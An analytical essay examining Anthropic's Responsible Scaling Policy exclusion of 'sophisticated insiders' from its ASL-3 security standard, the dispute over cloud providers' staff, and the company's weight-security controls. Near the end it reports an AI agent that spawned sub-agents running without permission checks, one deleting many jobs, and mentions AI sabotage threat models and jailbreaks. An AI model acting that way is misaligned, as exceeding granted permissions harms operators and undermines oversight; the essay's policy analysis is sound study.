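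Read narrowly, the phrase covers only machines from which a user could copy the weight files. A broader reading includes the computer clusters where researchers train, modify and test models, because the code they run there loads the weights. Greenblatt guessed something similar, that the phrase covers every way of working on the weights except through a restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. He thought a high fraction of employees might qualify. Taken literally, the phrase would make every employee who used an internal chatbot a sophisticated insider, because a server processes the weights whenever a model answers a question. The footnote doesn't rule out this reading, though Anthropic can't have meant it.

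To see how much the answer matters, suppose a company has 1,000 employees and consider three possible shares of staff who can request access.

| Share who can request access | Out of scope | Still in scope |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 people | 950 people |
| 30% | 300 people | 700 people |
| 60% | 600 people | 400 people |

If 50 people were out of scope, the company could vet each of them carefully and look into anything unusual they did, so the exclusion would be a limited concession. If 600 were, the standard would cover a minority of the staff, and the words "internal employees" in the main text would be misleading. The footnote is compatible with all three cases.

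The only indication of how many employees are involved is the changelog's reference to the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Anthropic doesn't say what the number is small relative to, but the same sentence discusses the large numbers of users who could get dangerous help from a model if someone found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's entire staff is small compared with that group, so readers can infer little from the phrase about the share of employees involved.

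Greenblatt also thought the change weakened oversight inside the company. Employees who understand security can judge Anthropic's by asking how easily they could steal the weights. Before the amendment, an engineer who realised she could easily do so had possible evidence that Anthropic was failing its own standard, and she could report it anonymously through a company channel. After the amendment, this is no longer evidence of a failure if she is one of the people who can request access, and those employees know the most about how the company protects the weights in practice.

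### Outsiders who use an insider's account

Greenblatt's other argument concerns criminal groups, which are still in scope. They often break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He was somewhat sceptical that, if the exclusion covers a large share of technical staff, Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without also meeting the old standard for insiders.

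A criminal group could send a researcher a convincing email, infect her laptop, wait until she logs in, and then use her session to request access to the weights. The request would appear to come from her. Defences that depend on knowing who is asking may fail, leaving only those that would also have to stop the researcher herself, such as a second person's approval or a limit on how much data can leave the network. A company that has no obligation to stop her has less reason to build those defences well.

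The number of people with access matters here too. Suppose, again as an invention, that criminals have a 1% chance each year of taking over any particular employee's account, and that the chances are independent. With *n* such accounts, the chance that they take over at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives about 40% for 50 accounts, 95% for 300 and nearly 100% for 600. Taking over an account is only the first step towards stealing a model, so these are not the chances of a theft. But they suggest that a company with hundreds of such accounts should plan for an intruder to eventually control one.

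As written, the amendment still requires Anthropic to stop an outside criminal who hijacks a researcher's account, because the footnote excludes people rather than accounts. Anthropic appears to read it the same way. It lists the compromise of employees' devices, for example through phishing, first among the attack routes it considered, and it expects its approval system to make the takeover of a single account less likely to expose the weights.

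The two threats also differ enough that a company could be well protected against hijacked accounts but poorly protected against the employees who own them. A hacker on another continent does not have the researcher's physical security key and may not know which colleague approves requests or what reason would sound convincing. Anthropic can stop some hackers with software that blocks unknown programs on staff laptops, but that software does not stop an employee who uses only approved tools.

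Greenblatt's argument is therefore strong but not decisive. Many of the same defences work against a researcher and against an organised criminal group using a researcher's account. If Anthropic's defences are good enough to stop the group, it has already built much of what it needs to stop the researcher, and the exclusion saves it little work. A large saving would be a reason to examine its protection against criminal groups more closely.

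Bribery is a harder case than hacking. Suppose a rival company's espionage team pays a researcher to copy the weights. The team is in scope and the researcher is not. For states, Anthropic settled the question by expressly excluding attacks through insiders, but it wrote no such exception for corporate spies or criminals. One could argue that the standard still covers the attack, because an attacker in scope is behind it. One could equally argue that it does not, because the person who takes the weights is a sophisticated insider. The same theft might count as a failure of the standard if the team hacked the researcher and not if it paid her. (The word "insider" raises a separate difficulty over the staff of cloud companies that host the models.)

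### Insiders in the 2026 policy

Anthropic addressed the most privileged insiders again when it rewrote the policy in 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach the threshold for automated research make a strong argument that their AI would not significantly help "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions or monitoring that even the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff could not get around.

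This is broader than the old standard in that it covers misuse of internal tools and unauthorised changes to a model as well as theft. But it is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. The company's own plan includes using AI to search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

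## Whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders

The May 2025 footnote classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights, but it does not specify whether other companies' staff can count as insiders. Many of those systems belong to other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude through their cloud services and run copies of the model in their own data centres. If their staff count as insiders, the standard does not cover anyone there with access to the machines. If they do not, a team at one of these companies trying to steal the weights would be a corporate espionage team, and Anthropic must be highly protected against those.

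The text of version 2.2 suggests that cloud providers' staff are not insiders. But in November 2025 a critic accused Anthropic of breaking its policy on this point, and two Anthropic employees replied that the May amendment had put the threat from these staff out of scope. One of them later described a narrower exclusion, which would leave most of that threat in scope.

### The case that Anthropic was in breach

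The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months before he published it as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude. It runs as follows:

1. Anthropic offers Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so copies of the weights must sit in many of their data centres. These appear to be ordinary data centres, not the specially secured ones that governments use.
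2. The ASL-3 Security Standard lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers in scope and makes no exception for teams at companies that host the weights.
3. A senior executive at a host could give such a team physical access to the machines and cover up the visit. Anthropic probably has no independent way to check who has touched them.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could copy the weights without much difficulty.
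5. Anthropic is therefore probably not highly protected against a group that it promised to be protected against.

Habryka objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised in its policy. He did not think the company had been especially reckless. He had long considered its security commitments unrealistically ambitious, and he was not sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

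The claim about physical access drew the most technical disagreement. One commenter replied that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee, however senior, can reach customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this. Habryka answered that ordinary data-centre hardware has a long record of failing against people with unrestricted physical access. He also cited an Anthropic paper on how data centres could protect a running model, and noted that most of the measures it described were not yet standard practice.

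Neither side had evidence about the particular machines that run Claude. A review of what Amazon's employees can do within the system is reassuring about a rogue technician, but less so about a company whose leaders have decided to get around the system, and it covers only one of the three hosts. Habryka was relying on general experience with such hardware. His claim is plausible but unproven. (He also guessed that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than the other two companies', which would widen the circle of possible thieves, but he stressed that he was not at all confident of this.)

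Anthropic could have argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft fall under the standard's exclusion for about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws. Neither of its employees used this defence. Habryka rejected it partly because the theft he described would not require such an attack, but the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, whatever method it uses. His other objection is stronger. If companies like these count, it is hard to see how the list could stop at about ten. The promise about corporate espionage would also not cover the companies with the strongest reasons to want a rival's model.

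### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including cloud environments. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka had named and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

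Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights, even with the support of its senior executives. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

That answer makes the earlier assurance much weaker. If the standard leaves out the people who run a data centre, Anthropic can apply it at every site and still be unprotected against them. Someone who read only Clinton's public comment would probably have taken it to mean that the hosts could not steal the weights.

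Holden Karnofsky, who also worked at Anthropic, wrote more directly that the threat Habryka described was out of scope and that the May amendment made this clear. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

The amendment makes this clear only if cloud providers' staff are insiders. Habryka had already argued that they were not, because everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic.

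### What "insider" means in the policy

Karnofsky defended the broader meaning by searching the web for "insider risk" and citing a page from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The page supports his reading, since its examples of insiders include contractors, vendors and repair staff with regular access. It also describes "third-party threats" from people who are not formal members of an organisation but have some access to its facilities, systems or networks for their work. A cloud provider is a vendor that Anthropic has entrusted with the weights.

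Cloud providers' staff are an imperfect fit, though, because most of CISA's examples are people the organisation itself trusts, or has given a badge, a computer or sensitive information. A technician in an Amazon data centre gets his badge from Amazon, and Anthropic may not know he exists. This also weakens Karnofsky's practical argument for treating everyone with authorised access as one category. He reasoned that extra protection against these people adds relatively little because a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members. Anthropic can limit access among its own researchers and vet them, but it does not hire or vet Amazon's technicians.

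Usage of "insider" in the field is mixed. One participant in the discussion searched RAND's report on securing model weights and found that it almost always mentions only employees when it discusses insider threats. In one place, however, it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are other kinds.

The policy's structure is better evidence than either source, and it points towards the narrower meaning. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", in a list with a separate entry for corporate espionage teams. In the ASL-2 baseline, it put the insider risk programme under "workforce" and vendor security under "supply chain".

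Both ASL-3 standards also contain a clause on third-party environments, which requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the other criteria even in "a third-party partner's environment that may have a different set of safeguards". Anthropic therefore foresaw that a host might protect the weights less well than it did, and it did not exempt models in those environments from the criteria.

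The clause does not make clear who counts as an insider. If the footnote excludes a host's staff, Anthropic could meet every criterion in the host's data centre without being able to stop those staff from stealing the model's weights. That would be an odd result, because the main new danger of running a model on another company's machines is that the other company controls them. A clause about those machines would achieve little if it ignored the host's staff.

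The clause also requires only documentation, and the policy promises the public no more than a summary of it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This requirement gave Anthropic an occasion to decide whether cloud providers' staff count as insiders before it signed with Microsoft, and by then it already had Habryka's argument.

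Habryka tested the broader meaning with an extreme case, in which Anthropic sends unencrypted weights to the heads of rival technology companies and asks them not to use the files. Anthropic would remain within its policy, because receiving the weights would have made the rivals insiders. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. That is surely true, but the standard concerns whether Anthropic can prevent a theft, not how it would respond to one. Habryka's example exposes a flaw in the broader meaning. It lets a hosting contract put another company's staff out of scope, as if they were one of Anthropic's own teams that had been given access to the weights.

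Habryka had discussed the wording with between 5 and 15 people, and he estimated a 75% chance that a neutral third party would agree with him. He also reported that Claude and Google's Gemini agreed with him. This is weak evidence, since he chose the people and framed the questions. Karnofsky was not persuaded that his own interpretation was the unusual one, though he was not confident about it either.

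### Access to the machines or permission to handle the weights

In their exchange, the two men tried to work out how many people the exclusion covered. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights". Karnofsky wrote that he had taken this to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy was worded differently, "even after asking around".

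These are very different groups. A technician may be able to walk up to a server, and an engineer may be able to log in to it, without either having permission to handle the model stored there. The table shows how each meaning changes the scope of version 2.2, with "host" standing for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

| Possible thief | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | The exclusion covers anyone authorised to handle the weights |
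|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher authorised to handle the weights | Out | Out | Out |
| Anthropic engineer with access to the machines only | Out | Out | In |
| Host's employee authorised to handle the weights | In, as part of an espionage team | Out | Out |
| Host's technician with access to the machines only | In, as part of an espionage team | Out | In |

Karnofsky accepted that his interpretation puts most of Habryka's scenario back in scope. He thought the groups in scope included employees of partner organisations who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that this was not his decision and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

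The reply changed from "this threat is out of scope" to "we are probably protected against it". Habryka pointed out that this revived his original charge, because he thought many people at the cloud providers could take the weights without ever having been authorised to handle them. Karnofsky guessed that taking them would be quite difficult, but he was not confident. The argument was again about physical access, and nobody in the discussion could settle that question from public evidence.

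Habryka was also surprised that anyone at the cloud providers might have authorised access to the weights, and he wondered whether this included their chief executives. Karnofsky replied that Habryka had misunderstood several of his points but preferred not to go through them all, and the exchange ended there.

Karnofsky's interpretation would also be reassuring about Anthropic's own staff, because the exclusion would cover far fewer people than its wording suggests. An engineer whose code runs on the same machines as a model, but who has no permission to handle the weights, would be in scope again. But the policy leaves unintentional ambiguities to the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and a forum comment by another employee does not bind the company. Six months after the amendment took effect, someone at Anthropic who knew the policy well had asked colleagues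 the reason for its wording and still did not know. It seems unlikely that the company applied the definition consistently during those months.

The column for Anthropic's staff in the table also has a weakness. Under it, the standard protects against a host's technician only if he belongs to an espionage team or another group on the list. A technician who steals alone, for money or out of conviction, is a more ordinary threat than an executive with a team of spies. But he has no obvious place on the list, because he is not an "internal employee" of Anthropic and may not belong to a criminal or hacktivist group.

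### How many people, and how likely a theft

All the figures in the exchange are guesses. Habryka understood the broader meaning of "sophisticated insider" to cover about 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he had consulted had expected 50 to 100, so the exclusion would cover 20 to 60 times as many people as they had thought.

Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He expected fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it to meet the definition. His estimate does not really contradict Habryka's, because Karnofsky was counting people with permission to handle the weights, while Habryka was counting people who could get to the machines. Habryka later spoke of hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with both the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights.

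Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three hosts had a team capable of this kind of work at about 50%. He gave about a 6% chance that one of them would think it worth trying to take a competitor's weights in a similar way within the next year. If only a company with a capable team would try, the chance is about 12% given that such a team exists. That seems high for a crime that would target a business partner and could send executives to prison. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka about this on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft even had a team spying on its American customers at roughly zero.

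Habryka answered with a hypothetical. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best AI model, that stealing Claude's weights would raise its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain, as a share of the company's value, is:

0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03

The expected loss is 10% of what getting caught would cost. It equals the gain when that cost is 30% of the company's value, so the theft pays only if the scandal would cost less. The result depends heavily on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50%, the theft stops paying once the scandal would cost 6% of the company's value. The calculation also leaves out the prison time that executives, unlike shareholders, would face.

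Habryka agreed that the gamble looked poor at the time, but he thought this could change within months as AI became more valuable. He compared such a theft to Volkswagen's emissions fraud, a serious crime committed for what he considered a smaller gain. That example shows that a large company can commit a serious crime, but it doesn't establish that a theft of this kind is likely.

The likelihood of a theft greatly affects the risk, but not whether Anthropic kept its promise. The standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams in general, with no exception for teams that probably won't attempt a theft.

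### What versions 3.0 to 3.4 did with the question

Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the wording in the next version of the policy. That version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), came about three months later and removed the disputed text without resolving the dispute. It dropped the list of attackers, the footnote and the clauses on third-party environments, and it does not define "insider".

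For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy now recommends that developers show, with a strong argument, that neither their products nor stolen model weights would greatly raise the chance of a lone user or a fairly small team causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", and gives central control of third-party applications and software updates as an example. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same wording, and no changelog entry since version 2.2 mentions cloud providers or the meaning of "insider".

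The promise that Habryka considered broken no longer exists. His scenario, in which a senior executive at a cloud provider plans and orders a theft of the weights, probably falls outside the current recommendation, which is roughly where Karnofsky, whose main concern was terrorists, thought it belonged. Such a theft is not opportunistic in the ordinary sense, and it would not make a small team more likely to cause a catastrophe unless the weights leaked further.

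Habryka had suggested three remedies, in order of preference: exempt the major hosts openly, use a different word for the excluded group, or at least define "insider". Anthropic adopted none of them in that form. It explained in version 3.0 that lists of specific controls for future models had proved "overly rigid" and that it preferred to focus on what a developer must argue and which actors the argument should address. Karnofsky had similarly concluded during the dispute that so much specific detail was probably a mistake. This view has some merit, but the detail in version 2.2 allowed Habryka to make a charge that could be checked. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a developer had failed to take precautions against opportunistic theft.

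Rival companies become relevant again at higher levels of capability. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This implies that until the regime exists, developers should treat one another as threats, including any cloud provider that also builds its own models.

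At the same threshold, the recommendation about malicious "employees and other insiders" implies that some insiders are not employees, but does not specify whether they include a host's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the new text in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that security must now protect against insiders and that Anthropic recommends that the industry extend this protection up to the chief executive. The first claim is too strong, because protection against insiders is also only recommended.

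Outside workers have since misused their access to Anthropic's models, though not to the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models for purposes outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the misuse from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. CISA would class these contractors as a third-party insider threat, but a definition limited to Anthropic's employees would exclude them.

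## What the security controls did about insiders

By May 2025, Anthropic had built at least one strong control against the employees its new footnote excluded from the security standard. Anyone who needed the model weights had to get a second person's approval. Other controls were unfinished, and Anthropic published too little for outsiders to judge how well any of the controls worked. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against these insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

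### The plan and the result

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, noting that many were already in place. The report Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 describes the controls the company had built by then. The table compares the controls most relevant to insiders.

| Control | Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
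|---|---|---|
| Insider threat programme | A structured programme that encourages staff to report risks | No description |
| Compartments | Several clearance levels, with permissions for each role | Permissions for each role and divided networks; no mention of clearance levels |
| Access to weights | Temporary access that other staff must approve | In place, with one approver for each request |
| Code review | Mandatory for production code | Extra reviews for some changes to the most sensitive code |
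| Simulated attacks | Outside experts simulate insider threats, among other attacks | Simulated attacks, with no mention of insiders |
| Decoys | Traps that include fake model weights | Traps, with no mention of fake weights |
| Limits on outgoing data | Not in the plan | In place, but "preliminary" |

Anthropic may have kept measures that are missing from the right-hand column. The report covers only selected controls, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about its traps. The ASL-2 baseline also required an insider risk programme already. Still, the plan treated insiders as a separate threat, which the report rarely does. The report's list of security measures mentions "insider threat protections" only once, as a duty of the partners that host Anthropic's models.

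### Approval by a second person

Each time employees needed temporary access to the weights, they had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and have someone else approve the request in real time.

The key mainly hinders outsiders who have stolen a password. The stated reason gives the approver something to judge, and requiring approval stops an employee from acting alone. The time limit means fewer people have access at any moment, so the security team has less to watch.

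Basic insiders have no right to request access, so this control, Anthropic's main safeguard on the weights, matters most for the people version 2.2 calls sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had just put those employees outside the scope of its security standard.

How much the approval requirement constrained insiders depends on the approvers. If a team makes 40 legitimate requests a week, its approvers will probably read the next one quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described this problem in a related setting. Employees often review commands before an AI coding tool runs them, and they have become less cautious because almost none of the commands are malicious. Anthropic has not published how often approvers refuse a request for the weights.

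### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as more unusual and experimental than its other controls. The limits restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the model weights. They rely on the files being large, and the weights of leading models already took up terabytes when RAND studied weight theft in 2024.

The time a file takes to leave is its size divided by the permitted rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at an invented limit of 100 million bits (100 megabits) per second, the calculation is:

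8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds

That is about 22 hours. Other limits give very different results:

| Invented limit, per second | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits | 9 days |
| 1 megabit | 93 days |

The limit protects the weights only if someone notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes. If the security team needs a full day to do that, a limit of 100 megabits per second is slightly too high, while a limit of 10 megabits per second leaves more than a week to spare.

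Ordinary text is tiny by comparison. A connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 200,000 English words every second, so a limit that would badly delay a thief might barely affect a service that sends out written answers. Research is harder to accommodate because it can involve moving large files. Anthropic found that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks.

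This control is especially valuable against the insiders Anthropic excluded because it doesn't depend on whether the company trusts the person. But it was also one of the least mature controls in May 2025. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before anyone noticed, which implies they were not yet that low when it released Claude Opus 4.

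### Software, code and monitoring

The other controls do more against outsiders and basic insiders. One is a list of approved software for staff laptops, which blocks simpler malware.

Code review guards against an insider who tries to weaken the systems that protect the weights. For its most sensitive code, Anthropic required a cryptographic signature on each change, which helps establish who made it. It also put particular teams in charge of critical parts of the code and used Claude to help review routine changes. These rules can hinder even a sophisticated insider if the change she wants to make needs another person's review.

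Anthropic collected security records in one place and set automatic alerts for suspicious activity. It also used decoys known as honeypots. No one has a legitimate reason to open a file of fake weights, for example, so an alarm from such a file is seldom false. Decoys are more likely to catch a basic insider exploring the network than a researcher who already knows where the real weights are. General monitoring covers both kinds of insider, and it may deter employees who know the company records their access.

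### The published figures and the unfinished work

Anthropic reported that it had introduced more than 100 new controls, though its announcement of the ASL-3 protections referred to "more than 100 different security controls" without calling them new. Either way, the number is a poor measure of the strength of the defences, because a control can be anything from a single laptop setting to the whole approval system, and Anthropic did not publish the list.

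The staffing figure is more informative. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just above the bottom of the expected range of 5–10%. It did not say how many of them worked on insider threats, or how many had jobs that were only "security-adjacent".

Anthropic acknowledged that work remained, listing "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. An exception lets some people or systems operate without a control, for example because the control would stop them from doing their jobs. Exceptions matter for insider risk because the staff who work most closely with the models may need them most. An outsider can't tell how much the exceptions weakened the approval system without knowing how many there were and whether any applied to the weights.

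In the announcement, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". If "sophisticated" meant the same there as in the footnote, Anthropic was acknowledging that its defences against the excluded employees were incomplete. In the same sentence it promised to improve its limits on outgoing data and its security in general, so the promise was not an admission that its defences against those employees were weak.

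### What outside auditors examined

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to plan audits, but not to complete them before releasing a model. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had already examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. A design review can establish whether the controls would work if everyone used them as intended, but not whether staff follow the procedures or whether the exceptions undermine them.

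Anthropic also listed four security certifications. One of them, SOC 2 Type 2, requires an auditor to check that controls have operated over a period of time. But these are general certifications that many technology companies hold, and they do not specifically test whether an employee could steal a model.

Anthropic expected its audit plans to include testing a sample of the controls and having leading experts run broad simulated attacks. It said it regularly worked with such experts, but its report does not include their findings or name the auditors who reviewed the design. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic could still have published the number of serious findings and how many it had fixed, or a short statement from an auditor about whether the tests covered insiders.

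### Where RAND's scale places insiders

RAND's five security levels offer an outside benchmark. Each level describes the attackers that a system should be able to thwart.

| RAND level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The standard operations of leading state cyber programmes |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

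ASL-2, which Anthropic designed to stop most opportunistic attackers, roughly matches level 2. ASL-3 under version 2.2 falls between levels 2 and 3 because it covers organised cybercrime but, among insiders, only those without access to the relevant systems.

RAND's measures for level 3 include interfaces that resist copying. RAND observed that staff use the weights often but rarely need to read the whole file freely, so a company can let them run a model through an interface that does not let them copy it. The company would then have to trust fewer employees with the weights themselves. Anthropic planned something similar in October 2024, when it promised its researchers easy-to-use tools "without direct access to model weights". In May 2025, it did not report how much progress it had made.

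Outside estimates put the leading AI companies close to level 3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, but stressed that the companies do not publish this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, put their security at roughly level 3. That seems too generous to Anthropic on insiders, given what the company has since written about its own defences.

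### Insider protection in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, nine months after the amendment, Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders, along with states that use novel attacks, from the attackers it aimed to be highly protected against under ASL-3. It explained that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is the clearest public evidence of how strong its insider defences were.

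The report defines the excluded group in two slightly different ways. A footnote repeats the May 2025 definition, which includes anyone who can request temporary access. Another passage excludes "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access", as though these were separate groups. This wording leaves unclear whether an unskilled employee who can only request access is out of scope.

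Anthropic listed ten notable controls in the same report. Four of them mainly hinder someone who has stolen an employee's login details:

- physical security keys;
- a rule that only approved devices can connect to systems that contain the weights;
- hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts;
- a block on sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

Approved-software lists and divided networks mainly slow down intruders and basic insiders. The other four controls also constrain employees with legitimate access: approval by a second person, limits on outgoing data, central monitoring, and technical restrictions that prevent saving the weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Anthropic removed some details about the approval system from the public version.

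The August 2026 risk report left the scope unchanged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the report lists ten controls and that Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have limitations, but not whether those limitations affect the controls that matter for insiders.

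According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also wrote that no leading AI developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks. This combines two very different problems. RAND expects a company to stop insiders at level 3 but the most capable states only at level 5. Even if a developer can't keep out a determined intelligence agency, it might still be able to stop an engineer who acts alone.

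Monitoring had gaps too. The blog describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring records to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee. The incident involved no theft, but a company that can't reconstruct what an employee's AI agent did would also struggle to investigate a dishonest employee who used one.

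Outside checks on the 2026 reports have mostly covered subjects other than insider threats. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* assessed the February report's argument about automated research, not the security of the weights. A METR employee did spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company had fixed by August. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August report, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

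In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide security effort because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes the company has allowed. This is stricter than limiting the speed of outgoing traffic.

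It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain model weights or customer data. This makes theft harder, but people who lost standing access and could still request temporary access would remain out of scope under the May 2025 definition.

The remaining plans are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. One idea dates from May 2025, when Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap, the company planned to finish an initial study of such networks by 15 May 2026 but postponed it to 30 September to focus on more immediate security work. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work,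 but had put little effort into the physical security these networks would need. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The goal most relevant to insiders is to have AI search Anthropic's development records for suspicious behaviour, which the company describes as moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The target date is 1 January 2027, more than 19 months after Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3. Anthropic also has a wider programme to strengthen its internal systems, which has included the physical security of its data centres since October. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of the improvements on its list by 1 July 2027.

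## Whether Anthropic's reasons for the insider change hold

Anthropic gave two reasons for excluding employees with access to the model weights, one about weapons and one about AI research. The weapons argument is defensible if a thief would keep the stolen model private but weak if he would publish it. The research argument is harder to defend because it leaves out what another developer could do with a stolen model.

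### The two arguments

Anthropic set out both arguments in two sentences of the version 2.2 changelog. The first concerns models past the CBRN-3 threshold:

1. The danger comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model.
2. This is "more likely to occur through a universal jailbreak than via model theft".
3. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the model.
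4. Those employees therefore do not significantly affect the risk, and the standard need not cover them.

A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many harmful requests. Once someone publishes one, anybody with an account can try it.

The second argument concerns models past AI R&D-4:

1. The danger is that AI systems will carry out sabotage inside the company on their own initiative.
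2. Such sabotage generally does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.
3. The standard therefore need not cover insiders who could steal them.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of the CBRN-3 threshold, so only the weapons argument mattered for that model. The research argument was about later models.

### One thief can supply many users

The first premise about weapons makes sense because very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that one person in ten million would try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. Among 100 million users of an unguarded model, about ten would try. If a thief passed copies to 1,000 people chosen at random, the chance that any of them would try is about 1 in 10,000. People who seek out a stolen model are not a random sample, so the real chance would be higher. But it is easy to see why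 Anthropic worried more about a jailbreak that everyone could use.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who defended the exclusion in November 2025, described the threat in terms of attackers instead of users. For models at this level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals or small groups of terrorists. This is compatible with the changelog, since wider access makes it more likely that such people are among the users. He thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain the threat, though he accepted that theft by a cloud provider could matter more once models were more capable.

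That is roughly what the lower ASL-2 Security Standard already requires. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic hardly needed the ASL-3 Security Standard for weapons at all, so his account supports a weaker standard for every attacker and not a special exception for insiders. Nor does it clearly excuse the company from stopping the excluded employees. Someone who takes a file she already has permission to open is about as opportunistic as a thief can be. (He was writing an informal comment, so the exact words may not deserve much weight.)

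The main gap in the weapons argument is between its third premise and its conclusion. Few employees could steal the model, but the first premise is about how many people end up with it, and one thief could publish the weights for everyone. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a leak is but doesn't limit how far it would spread. The argument should instead compare how many people a jailbreak would reach with how many a leak would reach.

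A stolen copy may also be more useful to an attacker than a jailbroken one. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic explained that making these weapons takes extensive knowledge and skill, often fails, and would usually require an attacker to consult the model repeatedly over a long period. Some jailbreaks make a model much less capable, and so less useful for this work. Stolen weights would give the thief the kind of "persistent and unfettered access" that Anthropic considered central to the threat.

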